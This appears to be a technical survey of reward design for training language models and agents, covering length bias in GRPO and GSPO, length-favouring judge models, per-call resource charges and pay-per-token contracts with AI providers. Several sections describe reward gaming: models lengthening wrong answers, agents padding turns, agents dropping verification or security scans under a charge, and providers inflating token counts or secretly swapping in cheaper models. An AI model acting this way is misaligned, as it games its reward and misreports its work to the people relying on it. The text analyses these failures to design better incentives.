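The original form divides by answer length, so if one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, training penalizes each of its tokens a tenth as much. This has the same effect as a reward that penalizes longer wrong answers less. Among right answers, the division favours short ones.

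*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and suggested that it might explain part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses. The correction, called Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of each attempt's own length. In the formula given in *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), the constant is based on the greatest length allowed. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives some questions more weight than others. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same length bias in every open-source program it examined for PPO, an older training method, although PPO's formula does not call for dividing by length.

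### How much the division matters

The bias doesn't necessarily make the average response longer. The scores in a group add up to zero, so if padding has no effect on the chance of success, the pressure to shorten right answers cancels the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. Within an attempt, however, a model that has already gone wrong and is likely to fail can reduce the penalty on each token by writing more, while a model that is about to answer correctly does better to finish. Wrong answers will therefore probably grow while right ones stay the same length or shrink, so developers should record the two lengths separately.

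*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this pattern in a small model trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, the model's wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer, while its right answers lengthened only slightly. The wrong answers did not grow in this way under a similar method that trained only on right answers. Samineni and colleagues conclude that GRPO's arithmetic, not better reasoning, is the main cause of longer responses.

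The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. It removed the wrong answers from training altogether and did not test the division by itself. The two models also failed on different puzzles. The model trained with GRPO solved 71 percent of them and the other model solved 54 percent, so the GRPO model's remaining failures were probably on harder puzzles, where a model tends to write more anyway.

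Other measurements suggest a smaller effect. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model before and after 100 steps of GRPO on 100 school mathematics questions. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. This fits the predicted pattern, but the wrong answers came from a set of only 100 questions, so the 5 percent increase in their length could be due to chance.

A length gap between right and wrong answers doesn't prove there is a hidden reward for length either. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that one model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones under GRPO. But Chen and colleagues measured a far larger gap in a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, which used 3,295 tokens on MATH problems when it was right and 14,442 when it was wrong. Such a gap can arise because hard questions lead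 to both long answers and mistakes. A better test is to track the length of wrong answers to the same questions throughout training, in two runs that differ only in the divisor.

*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared training on right answers, on wrong answers and on both. Its findings held under the corrected method, which is somewhat reassuring, but they concerned accuracy and robustness, so they provide little evidence about length. In the main experiment, a cap of 8,192 tokens lowered the larger model's AIME score by 3.9 points if it had trained only on wrong answers, and by 1.3 points if it had trained only on right ones. This difference would make sense if training on wrong answers alone had led the model to write more.

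*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction, which removes the two divisions, makes the updates noisier. Another method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token in it counts equally. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects that the update is then dominated by either the right or the wrong answers, whichever have more tokens in total. With two right answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong ones of 1,000 each, the wrong answers supply 2,000 of the 2,200 tokens and so carry 91 percent of the weight. Dividing each answer by its own length gives the two sides equal weight, but each token is again penalized less in a longer wrong answer. *Balanced Aggregation* finds neither choice fully satisfactory.

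This is why practical advice conflicts. Verma recommends dividing each response by its own length so that long answers don't have more influence than short ones. But the formula shows that this division spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly, an effect Verma mistakenly attributes to counting all tokens equally. Verma also suggests reading the training program's code to see what it divides by, which is sound advice because the choice often doesn't appear in the published equation.

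### Why GSPO made answers shorter

In a later method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the same division can have the opposite effect. GRPO and GSPO both limit how far a single update can change the model by leaving out parts of the data on which the model has already changed too much. GRPO leaves out individual tokens, while GSPO leaves out whole responses.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, call the length bias "not very significant" in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance. They argue that GSPO, with commonly used settings, leaves out more wrong answers than right ones, so the right answers dominate and dividing by length favours the short ones among them. When they trained the same model on questions about images with each method, changing nothing else, its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

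To remove the bias, Liu and colleagues multiply each response's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. The corrected method produced longer and more accurate answers:

| Model | Tokens per response, GSPO | Tokens per response, corrected | Average accuracy, GSPO | Average accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

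So a hidden preference for brevity can also do harm, and removing a length bias does not necessarily make responses shorter. Response length also depends on the training questions. When Liu and colleagues added mathematics problems that needed more reasoning, responses no longer shrank under GSPO.

Multiplying by length may not remove every bias. *ReSPO* (2026) describes another, which it credits to Shen and colleagues. GSPO compares the old and new versions of the model by the average change in log-probability per token. If that average is 0.001, a 100-token response has become about 1.1 times as likely and a 10,000-token response about 22,000 times as likely, but GSPO gives both the same weight. Using the true ratio would correct this but would make updates much more erratic.

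Nobody in this dispute denies that dividing by length treats long and short answers differently. The disagreement is over how far the effects cancel out, which depends on how many answers are right and which ones the trainer leaves out. There is little evidence that the division has a large effect on average length in GRPO, but a fixed divisor is a simple change and worth trying if wrong answers keep getting longer.

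### Judges that rank longer answers higher

When no program can check an answer, developers often use a language model to grade it. Any bias toward longer answers in its grades then becomes part of the reward.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. After accounting for which model wrote an answer and where it appeared in the list, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. For comparison, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

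If length itself caused the gain, a model trained on these rankings could move up 1.31 places by lengthening an answer from 200 tokens to 400, and another 1.31 by going from 400 to 800. Each extra token would add less than the one before, but more padding would always improve the ranking.

However, the study found only an association, because it did not pad answers to test whether the judges would then prefer them. A longer answer may mention a side effect or an alternative treatment that a shorter one leaves out, and completeness was one of the five things the judges had to grade. That criterion probably does not fully explain the preference for longer answers, since the judges agreed with their earlier verdicts on 91.5 percent of pairs when they ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say how much of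 the preference was deserved.

Two earlier findings strengthen the suspicion. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which language models still gave long answers high scores when the answers were paired with unrelated questions, so the length cannot have been helping the reader. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites research showing that much of the increase in reward for models trained with human feedback came from longer responses rather than better ones.

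Before using a judge, a developer can test whether it rewards length. The developer has someone rewrite a sample of answers at twice the length without adding information, then has the judge grade both versions. If the padded versions score higher, the difference is how much the judge rewards length alone. Pairing long answers with the wrong questions is a cruder check but needs no rewriting.

If the judge fails, the developer can ask it to look for particular facts and count each one once, as the reward for necessary evidence does, so that restating a fact earns nothing. Where no list of facts exists, the developer can have the judge compare only answers of similar length. A third option is to subtract only the premium that the padding test revealed. Subtracting the whole 1.31 places would also penalize answers that are longer because they tell the doctor more.

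## Charging an agent for the resources it uses

A developer who wants an agent to stop wasting a resource can subtract something from the reward for each unit the agent uses. The amount subtracted is the resource price, and the reward takes this general form:

reward = value of the outcome − price × units used

An agent charged for each unit of a resource does best by using another unit only when that unit adds more to the expected value of the outcome than its price. A cost-sharing contract applies the same idea by making the contractor pay part of every extra dollar spent.

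### Where the agent stops

In the sixteen-search example, a right answer is worth 1, each search halves the chance of failure, and each search uses resources worth 0.05 to the principal. The reward can deduct a different amount for each search.

| Price per search | Searches the agent makes | Chance of success | Net value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1.0000 | 0.2000 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.9844 | 0.6844 |
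| 0.05 | 4 | 0.9375 | 0.7375 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.8750 | 0.7250 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.7500 | 0.6500 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.05, the agent stops after four searches, which is the best number. At 0.20 it stops after two, because a third would add only 0.125 to the probability of success. That probability falls from 0.94 to 0.75. The developer doesn't need to find the exact price, since anything between about 0.031 and 0.0625 leads to four searches. Even a price of 0.20 leaves the principal far better off than charging nothing. But above 0.50 the agent never searches, which is worse than having no price.

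### Working out the price from real costs

The best price for a resource is its real cost, expressed in the same units as the outcome. If a right answer is worth $0.20 and a search costs $0.01, the price per search should be 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05. If the search engine raised its fee to $0.04, the price should rise to 0.20, and the best number of searches would be two.

A tool call uses resources beyond its fee, because an agent usually keeps each result in its working text and processes it again on every later turn. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to make 59 percent fewer tool calls, and the amount of text it processed fell by 67 percent. The charge for a call should include this later processing.

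A developer can also estimate the value of extra resource use. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut short a model's reasoning on mathematics problems and made the model answer immediately. With the first three quarters of its reasoning, the model kept over 90 percent of its right answers. The full reasoning averaged 2,391 tokens, so the last 600 or so accounted for fewer than one in ten of the right answers. If the penalty for 1,000 tokens is more than about 0.17 of the reward for a right answer, the last quarter of the reasoning was not worth generating.

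### Raising the price until use meets a budget

Sometimes a developer knows the budget but not the price. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for finding the best result within a limit, adjusts the price during training:

1. Choose a budget for average use, and start with a price of zero.
2. Train the agent for a while at the current price.
3. Measure its average use.
4. Set the new price to the old price + step size × (average use − budget), but never below zero.
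5. Repeat until average use settles at or below the budget.

Suppose the budget is 4 searches, the step size is 0.002 and the agent adapts fully to each price. The agent starts with 16 searches, which is 12 over budget, so the price rises to 0.024. It then makes 5 searches, and the price rises by 0.002 at a time until it reaches 0.032. At that price the agent makes 4 searches, which matches the budget, so the price stops changing.

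The principal can also use the final price to judge the budget. With a budget of two searches, the price would settle just above 0.125, well over the real cost of 0.05, so the principal would gain by allowing a third search.

A large step size is risky. With a step of 0.05, the first update would raise the price to 0.60 and the agent would stop searching. In this calculation, the price then falls and the agent starts searching again. A real model may not recover, because once it stops searching, it can no longer learn from its attempts how much searching helps.

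### How GRPO can inflate a price

When every attempt in a group succeeds, a small penalty for resource use can become the entire training signal under GRPO, as a small bonus can. One example uses a search penalty of 0.05 and groups in which two attempts make two searches each and the other two make four each. All four attempts succeed in about half of these groups.

Averaged over every combination of right and wrong answers, the two-search attempts score about 0.65 higher than the four-search attempts, even though their expected reward is 0.0875 lower. Training would therefore push the agent towards two searches when four are better, even though the search penalty is set correctly. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, removes this distortion.

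### Why one price for every task causes trouble

In principle, the same penalty per unit of resource can suit all tasks with equally valuable outcomes, because the agent would search longer on tasks where searching helps more. But using a single penalty causes problems while the agent is still learning.

Suppose one question needs a single fact and another needs five, with one search for each fact and no credit for a partial answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each search subtracts 0.15, searching is worthwhile on the first question if the agent succeeds more than 15 percent of the time, but on the second only if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time. An agent that could reach 90 percent on the second question with practice may give up on it before then.

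*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed penalty for search calls. The agent searched far less and was less accurate than one trained on answers alone, and training collapsed around step 250. A fixed penalty also reduced accuracy in *ProMMSearchAgent*. These runs show that a fixed penalty can do harm, but a smaller one, or one used without GRPO's division, might have done better.

Tang and colleagues add that the set of questions that require searching changes during training. The share of questions their model could answer without searching rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300. This is a good reason not to fix the labels on questions before training, but a weaker objection to penalizing each search, because a search that has stopped helping no longer adds enough reward to offset its penalty.

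### Free calls in proportion to the task

One remedy is to charge only for calls beyond an allowance that grows with the task. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models on tasks such as managing a calendar or a bank account, where a reference solution lists the necessary calls. The allowance is the number of calls in the reference solution plus half as many again, rounded up. The penalty, which carries a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, is

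0.5 × (calls beyond the allowance) / allowance.

| Calls in the reference solution | Allowance | Cost of each call beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.0050 |

On longer tasks, the agent therefore gets more penalty-free calls and a smaller penalty for each call after that. The penalty-free calls leave room to look something up or recover from a mistake.

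Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the allowance by retraining one model without the extra half, so that even the first call beyond the reference number was penalized. They also trained a version with no penalty.

| Penalty | Multi-turn tool use | Customer-service conversations | General tool skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra free calls | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No extra free calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
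| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

On two of the three tests, the strict penalty did worse than no penalty. These differences may be partly due to chance. The first score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers had a different model write the training data, almost as much as it fell without the extra free calls. They described the results of the training-data comparison as within noise.

Like the F1 reward for chemistry questions, the method needs a reference list of calls for every task.

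### Charging when the model could have answered unaided

Tang and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with one that depends on what the model can currently do. It attempts each question several times with search switched off and several times with it on. The charge then follows one of three rules, where N is the number of searches:

- If at least two attempts without search succeed, each search costs α, so the charge is α × N.
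- If no attempt without search succeeds but some with search do, the charge is α × max(0, N − M), where M is the fewest searches in any successful attempt.
- Otherwise, searching is free.

The charge applies only when the answer is fully correct, so the agent can't gain by failing quickly. It starts only after the model has trained on answers alone and its results on a separate set of questions have stopped improving.

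The researchers compared the result with Search-R1, which rewards correct answers, and HiPRAG, which also rewards the quality of individual search steps. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

| Method | Smaller model: accuracy | Smaller model: searches | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
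| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

On average, the larger SAAS model was about a point less accurate than HiPRAG and made fewer than half as many searches. Some losses don't show up in the averages. On one set of everyday questions, the smaller SAAS model scored 43.6 percent and HiPRAG scored 52.5 percent.

Timing mattered most in the follow-up tests. Applying the charge from the start reduced the smaller model's searches to 0.95 per question, but its accuracy fell to 40.9 percent. When the researchers decided before training which questions needed a search and never updated those decisions, accuracy was 42.8 percent.

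The charge applies only to right answers, so the agent can search without penalty whenever it fails. The minimum M can also be too low, because a single lucky attempt can set it. If one attempt happens to succeed after one search, a careful attempt that uses three is charged for two of them. The larger model still searched on about 46 percent of the questions it could have answered unaided, compared with 83 percent for Search-R1.

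### Two prices in one model

A minimum taken from the model's own attempts can also become stricter as those attempts get shorter. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with an earlier method, OTC-PO, which compares each attempt with the shortest correct one in its group. After step 300, the model averaged 0.01 tool calls per attempt.

Their own method fixes a budget for each task before training. A judge model reduces a recorded successful attempt to its essential steps, and the number of steps is the budget. The reward is

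delivered value × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))].

The delivered value is 1 for a right answer and up to 0.30 for a wrong one, depending on how much of the necessary evidence the agent found. The cost u is the number of calls, with exact repeats counted twice, divided by the budget, plus the share of the necessary evidence the agent missed. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so the part in square brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

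The factor γ sets the price. A tag in the prompt asks for low or high effort, with γ = 1.5 for low and 1/1.5 for high. Near the budget, a call therefore costs 1.5² = 2.25 times as much at low effort. For a right answer with all the evidence found and a budget of four calls, the rewards are:

| Calls | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
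| 8 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A right answer always earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.45, so a right answer scores higher no matter how many calls it took. The agent may still accept a lower chance of success to save calls. If we ignore the credit for failures, a 76 percent chance of success with two calls has the same expected reward at low effort as certain success with four.

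Two features guard against a collapse in the number of calls. An attempt with no calls has found no evidence, so it counts as having used the whole budget even if the answer is right. Each GRPO group also includes the recorded successful attempt. If every new attempt fails without making a call, the recorded success raises the group's average, so the failures get negative scores.

The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require several tools.

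| Model size | Before training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

Calls fell at every model size, and success rates rose or held steady. The tags alone did not produce this result. Giving the low-effort tag to the untrained 9-billion-parameter model removed only 1.25 calls per question and lowered its success rate by 3.2 points.

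Over half of the 9-billion-parameter model's saving at low effort came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and almost all of those attempts had failed. Where there was less waste to remove, the penalty reduced useful work. On four sets of shorter questions, the model became less accurate at both settings. On one set, its success rate at low effort fell from 75.8 to 63.2 percent.

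Calls did not collapse at any model size. However, OTC-PO collapsed only in the largest model, and none of the follow-up tests removed only the floor, so they don't show how much the floor contributed.

### A reward that rises, levels off and then falls

The reward for turns in *SearchArt* combines a bonus for using enough turns with a charge for using too many. With a limit of 100 turns, it has these values, before the weight that scales it in the total reward:

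| Turns | Reward for turns | Effect of one more turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.75 | +0.11 |
| 15 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 20 to 69 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 90 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

The flat stretch lets the agent take as many turns as a question needs, within a wide range, and the falling part discourages endless loops. But the rising part again rewards the agent for using more turns, whether or not its answer is right. An agent that has found the answer by turn 5 can therefore raise this part of its reward from −0.75 to 1 by taking 15 unnecessary turns.

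The training questions limit this problem because the recorded solutions to the search questions took between 20 and 149 turns. An agent has little chance to pad its work on a question that needs 20 turns. The danger is greater if users later ask the trained agent easier questions.

Over the whole training process, the agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, rose from 61.0 to 70.1 percent, and its average number of turns rose from 34.1 to 37.6. The median stayed at 20 turns, while the 90th percentile rose from 81 to 98.8. These figures reflect all of the training, so they can't isolate the effect of the reward for turns, but long attempts remained common. The developers also found that many attempts that ran out of space were full of repetitive searches, and they added a separate penalty for those.

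A developer who only wants to stop the agent from giving up early could remove the penalty on turns up to the threshold and rely on the reward for right answers.

### Charging for longer reasoning

The same form of reward can penalize token use. Han and colleagues gave correct answers a length reward that ranged from 1.19 for the shortest in a group to 0.05 for the longest. They then varied the weights on length and accuracy for a small model. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests.

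| Weight on length | Weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 60.3% | 4,482 |

The rows run from the lowest weight on length, relative to accuracy, to the highest. Answers don't get steadily shorter down the table, and the highest weight produced longer answers than no length reward at all. The paper's explanation is that the all-or-nothing accuracy reward gives a stronger signal than the gradual length reward. That would also apply to the row with the shortest answers, so differences between single training runs may explain part of the pattern. A developer has to measure the effect of a penalty on resource use, because a larger penalty doesn't reliably reduce use.

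Part of the difficulty may come from comparing lengths only within a group. If the correct answers range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, 1,000 extra tokens add about 0.29 to the penalty. If they range from 2,000 to 2,100, 100 extra tokens add 1.14. The penalty per token therefore has no fixed relation to what a token actually costs.

When wrong answers could also receive the length reward, accuracy was 60.2 percent and answers averaged 4,658 tokens. The fall in accuracy makes sense, since the shortest wrong answer could receive a total reward of 1.29, more than the 1.05 available to the longest right one. The length is harder to explain, because this reward should have favoured short answers.

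### Rewarding length first and charging for it later

*Not All Tokens Matter* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a constant penalty per token makes a model use fewer tokens before it has learned to solve hard problems. Under a constant penalty, the best length is where one more token adds just enough accuracy to offset its penalty. This is always shorter than the length at which accuracy stops rising.

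The BINGO method changes the reward during training. A separate model sorts tokens into significant ones, such as numbers and steps in a derivation, and insignificant ones, such as filler. Insignificant tokens always lower the reward. In wrong answers, significant tokens reduce the penalty while accuracy is rising. Once accuracy rises more slowly than a set rate, they increase the penalty instead, by an amount per token that grows with each training step.

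On 500 competition problems, BINGO scored 82.2 percent with 894 tokens per answer, compared with 81.4 percent and 2,771 tokens for ordinary training. Two simpler versions lacked the switch from rewarding length to penalizing it. The one that rewarded length in wrong answers scored 81.4 percent with 1,734 tokens, and the one that didn't scored 77.8 percent with 1,400. The early reward seems to have helped accuracy, and the later penalty removed much of the extra length.

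The theoretical argument is less persuasive. Stopping short of maximum accuracy is a mistake only if the number of tokens used doesn't matter. A constant penalty per token also has the same best stopping point as a changing penalty that ends at the same level, so any advantage of the changing penalty has to come from what the model learns before it reaches that level. The theory also assumes that more reasoning never makes answers less accurate, but Han and colleagues found that cutting reasoning short turned some wrong answers into right ones.

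The early phase is also risky because it reduces the penalty for long failures, as did the reward that led Yeo and colleagues' model to repeat itself. Sorting the tokens and ending the incentive limit the damage, but an agent could still pad its output with numbers and equations. The results from *SAAS* suggest a safer order. In its first phase, searches were neither rewarded nor charged, and the smaller model learned to make about two per question. The charge then cut this to below one, and the quality of its answers dropped only slightly. If a resource already helps the model, an initial period without charges may be enough, with no need to reward use.

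### What a price can damage

Penalizing resource use discourages any use whose benefit the outcome measure misses, such as checking an answer. In one GAIA task, the 27-billion-parameter model from *CARE-PO* looked up a figure from a clinical trial. It made three calls at low effort and seven at high effort, and the four extra calls all checked the trial's identifier or recalculated the figure. Both answers were right, so the checks lowered the reward without improving the measured outcome.

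Ye and colleagues had a judge model label the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model stopped making at low effort. The judge classed 58 percent as repeats, 20 percent as calls that brought nothing new and 21 percent as necessary. The model dropped about one necessary call per question, although its success rate hardly changed. It may have dropped more useful checks than that, because the judge counted further confirmation of an established fact as removable, and a check that finds no error always looks removable afterwards.

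Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 percent of its answers are wrong. A check would correct half of those errors, but running it deducts 0.05 from the reward. The agent skips the check because it adds only 0.02 to the chance of a right answer. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, each corrected error avoids a loss of 10 and gains 1, so the check is worth 0.02 × 11 = 0.22. The deduction of 0.05 is correct here, but the reward for a wrong answer should be −10 instead of 0.

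Safety tests are more vulnerable to such a charge, because their benefit may never show up in training. Suppose one program in 200 has a security flaw that a scan would find but the graded tests would not. If there is no charge for scanning, the reward is the same with or without it, and a habit of scanning from earlier training can survive. Any charge makes scanning lower the reward. Yet if a breach does 100 times as much harm as a working program does good, each scan is worth half as much as a working program on average.

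To protect the scans, a developer can require a particular scan before the work earns any reward, leave the first run free, and charge for repeats unless the program has changed. For checks that nobody can specify in advance, the developer can inspect a random sample of finished work more thoroughly than the usual grader does, and reduce the reward by the full harm of any error found. Lowering the charge for everything would also protect the scans, but it would bring back the useless searches. Exempting any call that the agent describes as a check would give it a reason to describe every call that way.

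## Paying AI providers by the token or by the result

A company that buys answers from someone else's model can't adjust the reward during training. The provider runs the model on its own computers and bills the company, so the provider is the agent and its pricing determines its reward. Most providers charge a fixed price per token, and the buyer sees the finished text but little of how the provider produced it.

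### What a price per token rewards

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 per million to generate them. The table shows the provider's profit on an honest answer of 1,000 tokens, followed by three ways to raise that profit. All amounts are in cents.

| What the provider does | Bill | Provider's cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an honest answer of 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
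| Adds 500 tokens of padding | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Uses a model that costs $1 per million tokens | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reports 500 tokens that it never generated | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Sreenivas and Larson (2026) warn in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that an agent paid by the token gains by being wordy, overthinking simple problems and secretly using a cheaper model. In this example, the agent profits most by overstating its token count, because tokens it never generated cost it nothing.

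Buyers can notice padding and switch providers. It is harder for them to tell when a provider has substituted a cheaper model, since even a good model sometimes gives a bad answer. Buyers also can't count tokens they never see. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models return only a short summary of their reasoning, but the user pays for all of it.

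Under a flat monthly subscription, an AI provider earns nothing extra when it uses more tokens. But *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that this pricing encourages the provider to save money by lowering quality.

### One text, several token counts

Even when buyers can see the whole text, they may not be able to check the token count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the bill for the same word. It could also win customers who compare prices by advertising half the usual price per token, then report twice as many tokens.

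One safeguard is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each reported token. Models often pick each token from a shortlist of likely ones, so a false split of the text into tokens may contain one that the model could not have chosen. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest believable split is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider can overcharge with any believable split that is longer than the one the model produced. The researchers wrote a simple program that looks for such a split and reports the true count if it fails.

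The researchers tested the program on 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. With a small Llama model, it raised the token count by up to 11.2 percent when the shortlists covered 99 percent of the probability. The figure fell to 1.8 percent at 95 percent coverage and 0.28 percent at 90 percent, because shorter shortlists rule out more false splits. In all three cases, the extra revenue could exceed the cost of running the program. The tests used a setting that makes a model's choices more varied, as in creative writing, and also makes false splits easier to hide. The paper doesn't accuse any provider of using such a program.

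### Charging by the character

The paper's remedy is to charge by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. To prevent this, every split must cost the same, including the split into single characters, so the price of a text must be the sum of the prices of its characters. The price of "Damascus" is then the sum of the prices of its eight characters, however the provider splits it.

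A provider can convert its price per token to a price per character by multiplying it by the average number of tokens per character. At an average of 0.25 tokens per character, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The provider's average profit margin stays about the same, but its margin on individual answers varies. In the tests, a provider that used to make 20 percent on every answer would lose money on 7.6 percent of them. These answers had few characters per token, as with answers to prompts in languages other than English. The rule allows different prices for different characters, so the provider could charge more for a Chinese character than for a Latin letter.

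Charging by the character stops providers from earning more by overstating how many tokens a text was split into. But Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still earn more by making its model wordier. Charging by the character also doesn't protect buyers who pay for hidden reasoning, because they can't count its characters.

Buyers who can't change the price list may be able to have the token counts audited. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), a trusted outsider sends a provider a series of queries and tests the reported counts statistically. The test detected false reporting after fewer than about 70 answers, with less than a 5 percent chance of flagging an honest provider. Hoque and colleagues counter that no audit can guarantee honest counts if its evidence comes from the provider.

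### Paying only for work that passes

A provider that charges per character or reports an honest count can still use a cheaper model. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) proposed an early form of pay for performance to deal with this in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. The buyer announces in advance how much it will pay for each quality score. The provider then chooses a model and sends the answer, an automatic judge scores it, and the buyer pays the announced amount.

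Suppose a better model costs the provider 10 cents per answer and passes the judge's test 80 percent of the time. A cheaper one costs 2 cents and passes 60 percent of the time. All amounts in the table are average cents per answer.

| What the buyer pays | Profit with the better model | Profit with the cheaper model | Buyer's payment with the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents for any answer | 5 | 13 | 15 |
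| 30 cents for a pass, nothing for a failure | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| 40 cents for a pass, nothing for a failure | 22 | 22 | 32 |
| 50 cents for a pass, nothing for a failure | 30 | 28 | 40 |

Paying for results gives the provider a reason to use the more expensive model only if the payment per pass exceeds the difference in cost divided by the difference in pass rate, which is 8 / 0.20 = 40 cents. At 30 cents per pass, the provider still earns more by using the cheaper model.

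This makes hidden work expensive for the buyer. If the buyer could see which model it was getting and bought either at cost, it would do best to choose the better one whenever a passing answer was worth more than 40 cents. When the buyer must pay an average of 32 cents to be sure of getting the better model, that threshold rises to $1.50. If a passing answer is worth less than that, the buyer does better to order the cheaper model openly.

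Mistakes by the judge raise the price further. If it misjudges one answer in ten, the pass rates become 74 and 58 percent, and the payment has to rise to 50 cents. For code, the judge can be a set of tests. For conversation, Saig and colleagues used scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 had given. If such a judge scores longer answers higher, the payment may again reward length.

They calculated contracts for three Llama models, the largest of which used about $0.64 of electricity per million tokens. Among contracts that never pay less for a higher score, the lowest average payment was $4.19 per million tokens if the buyer knew the provider's costs, and $4.82 if the buyer knew only an upper limit on how much those costs differed. The second figure is more than seven times the electricity cost, though that estimate leaves out hardware. Allowing contracts to pay less for a higher score cut the averages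 to $0.86 and $0.92 but raised the largest single payment to more than $73. On programming tasks, the easier set of problems required the higher payment because the models' pass rates were closer together.

A buyer can instead look for the contract with the lowest maximum payment. When higher scores could never earn less than lower ones, this contract had three levels: nothing for poor answers, a basic payment for most answers and a bonus for the best.

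### Cheaper checks, early exits and shared value

A buyer can reduce the cost of judging answers by inspecting only some of them closely. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the buyer starts with a cheap check, such as a few tests on a program, and uses the result to decide whether to pay for a fuller one. The paper rules out as unrealistic any contract in which the buyer inspects very rarely but promises an enormous payment when it does, even though such a contract could in theory make inspection almost free. In one version of the model, the buyer can't pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one.

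Payment per success can also fail when the buyer is free to stop. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.1, which succeeded on 61 percent of tasks at a cost of 27.03, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on 50 percent at a cost of 8.05. By the earlier formula, a payment of about 173 per success would make Opus the more profitable choice over a fixed number of tasks.

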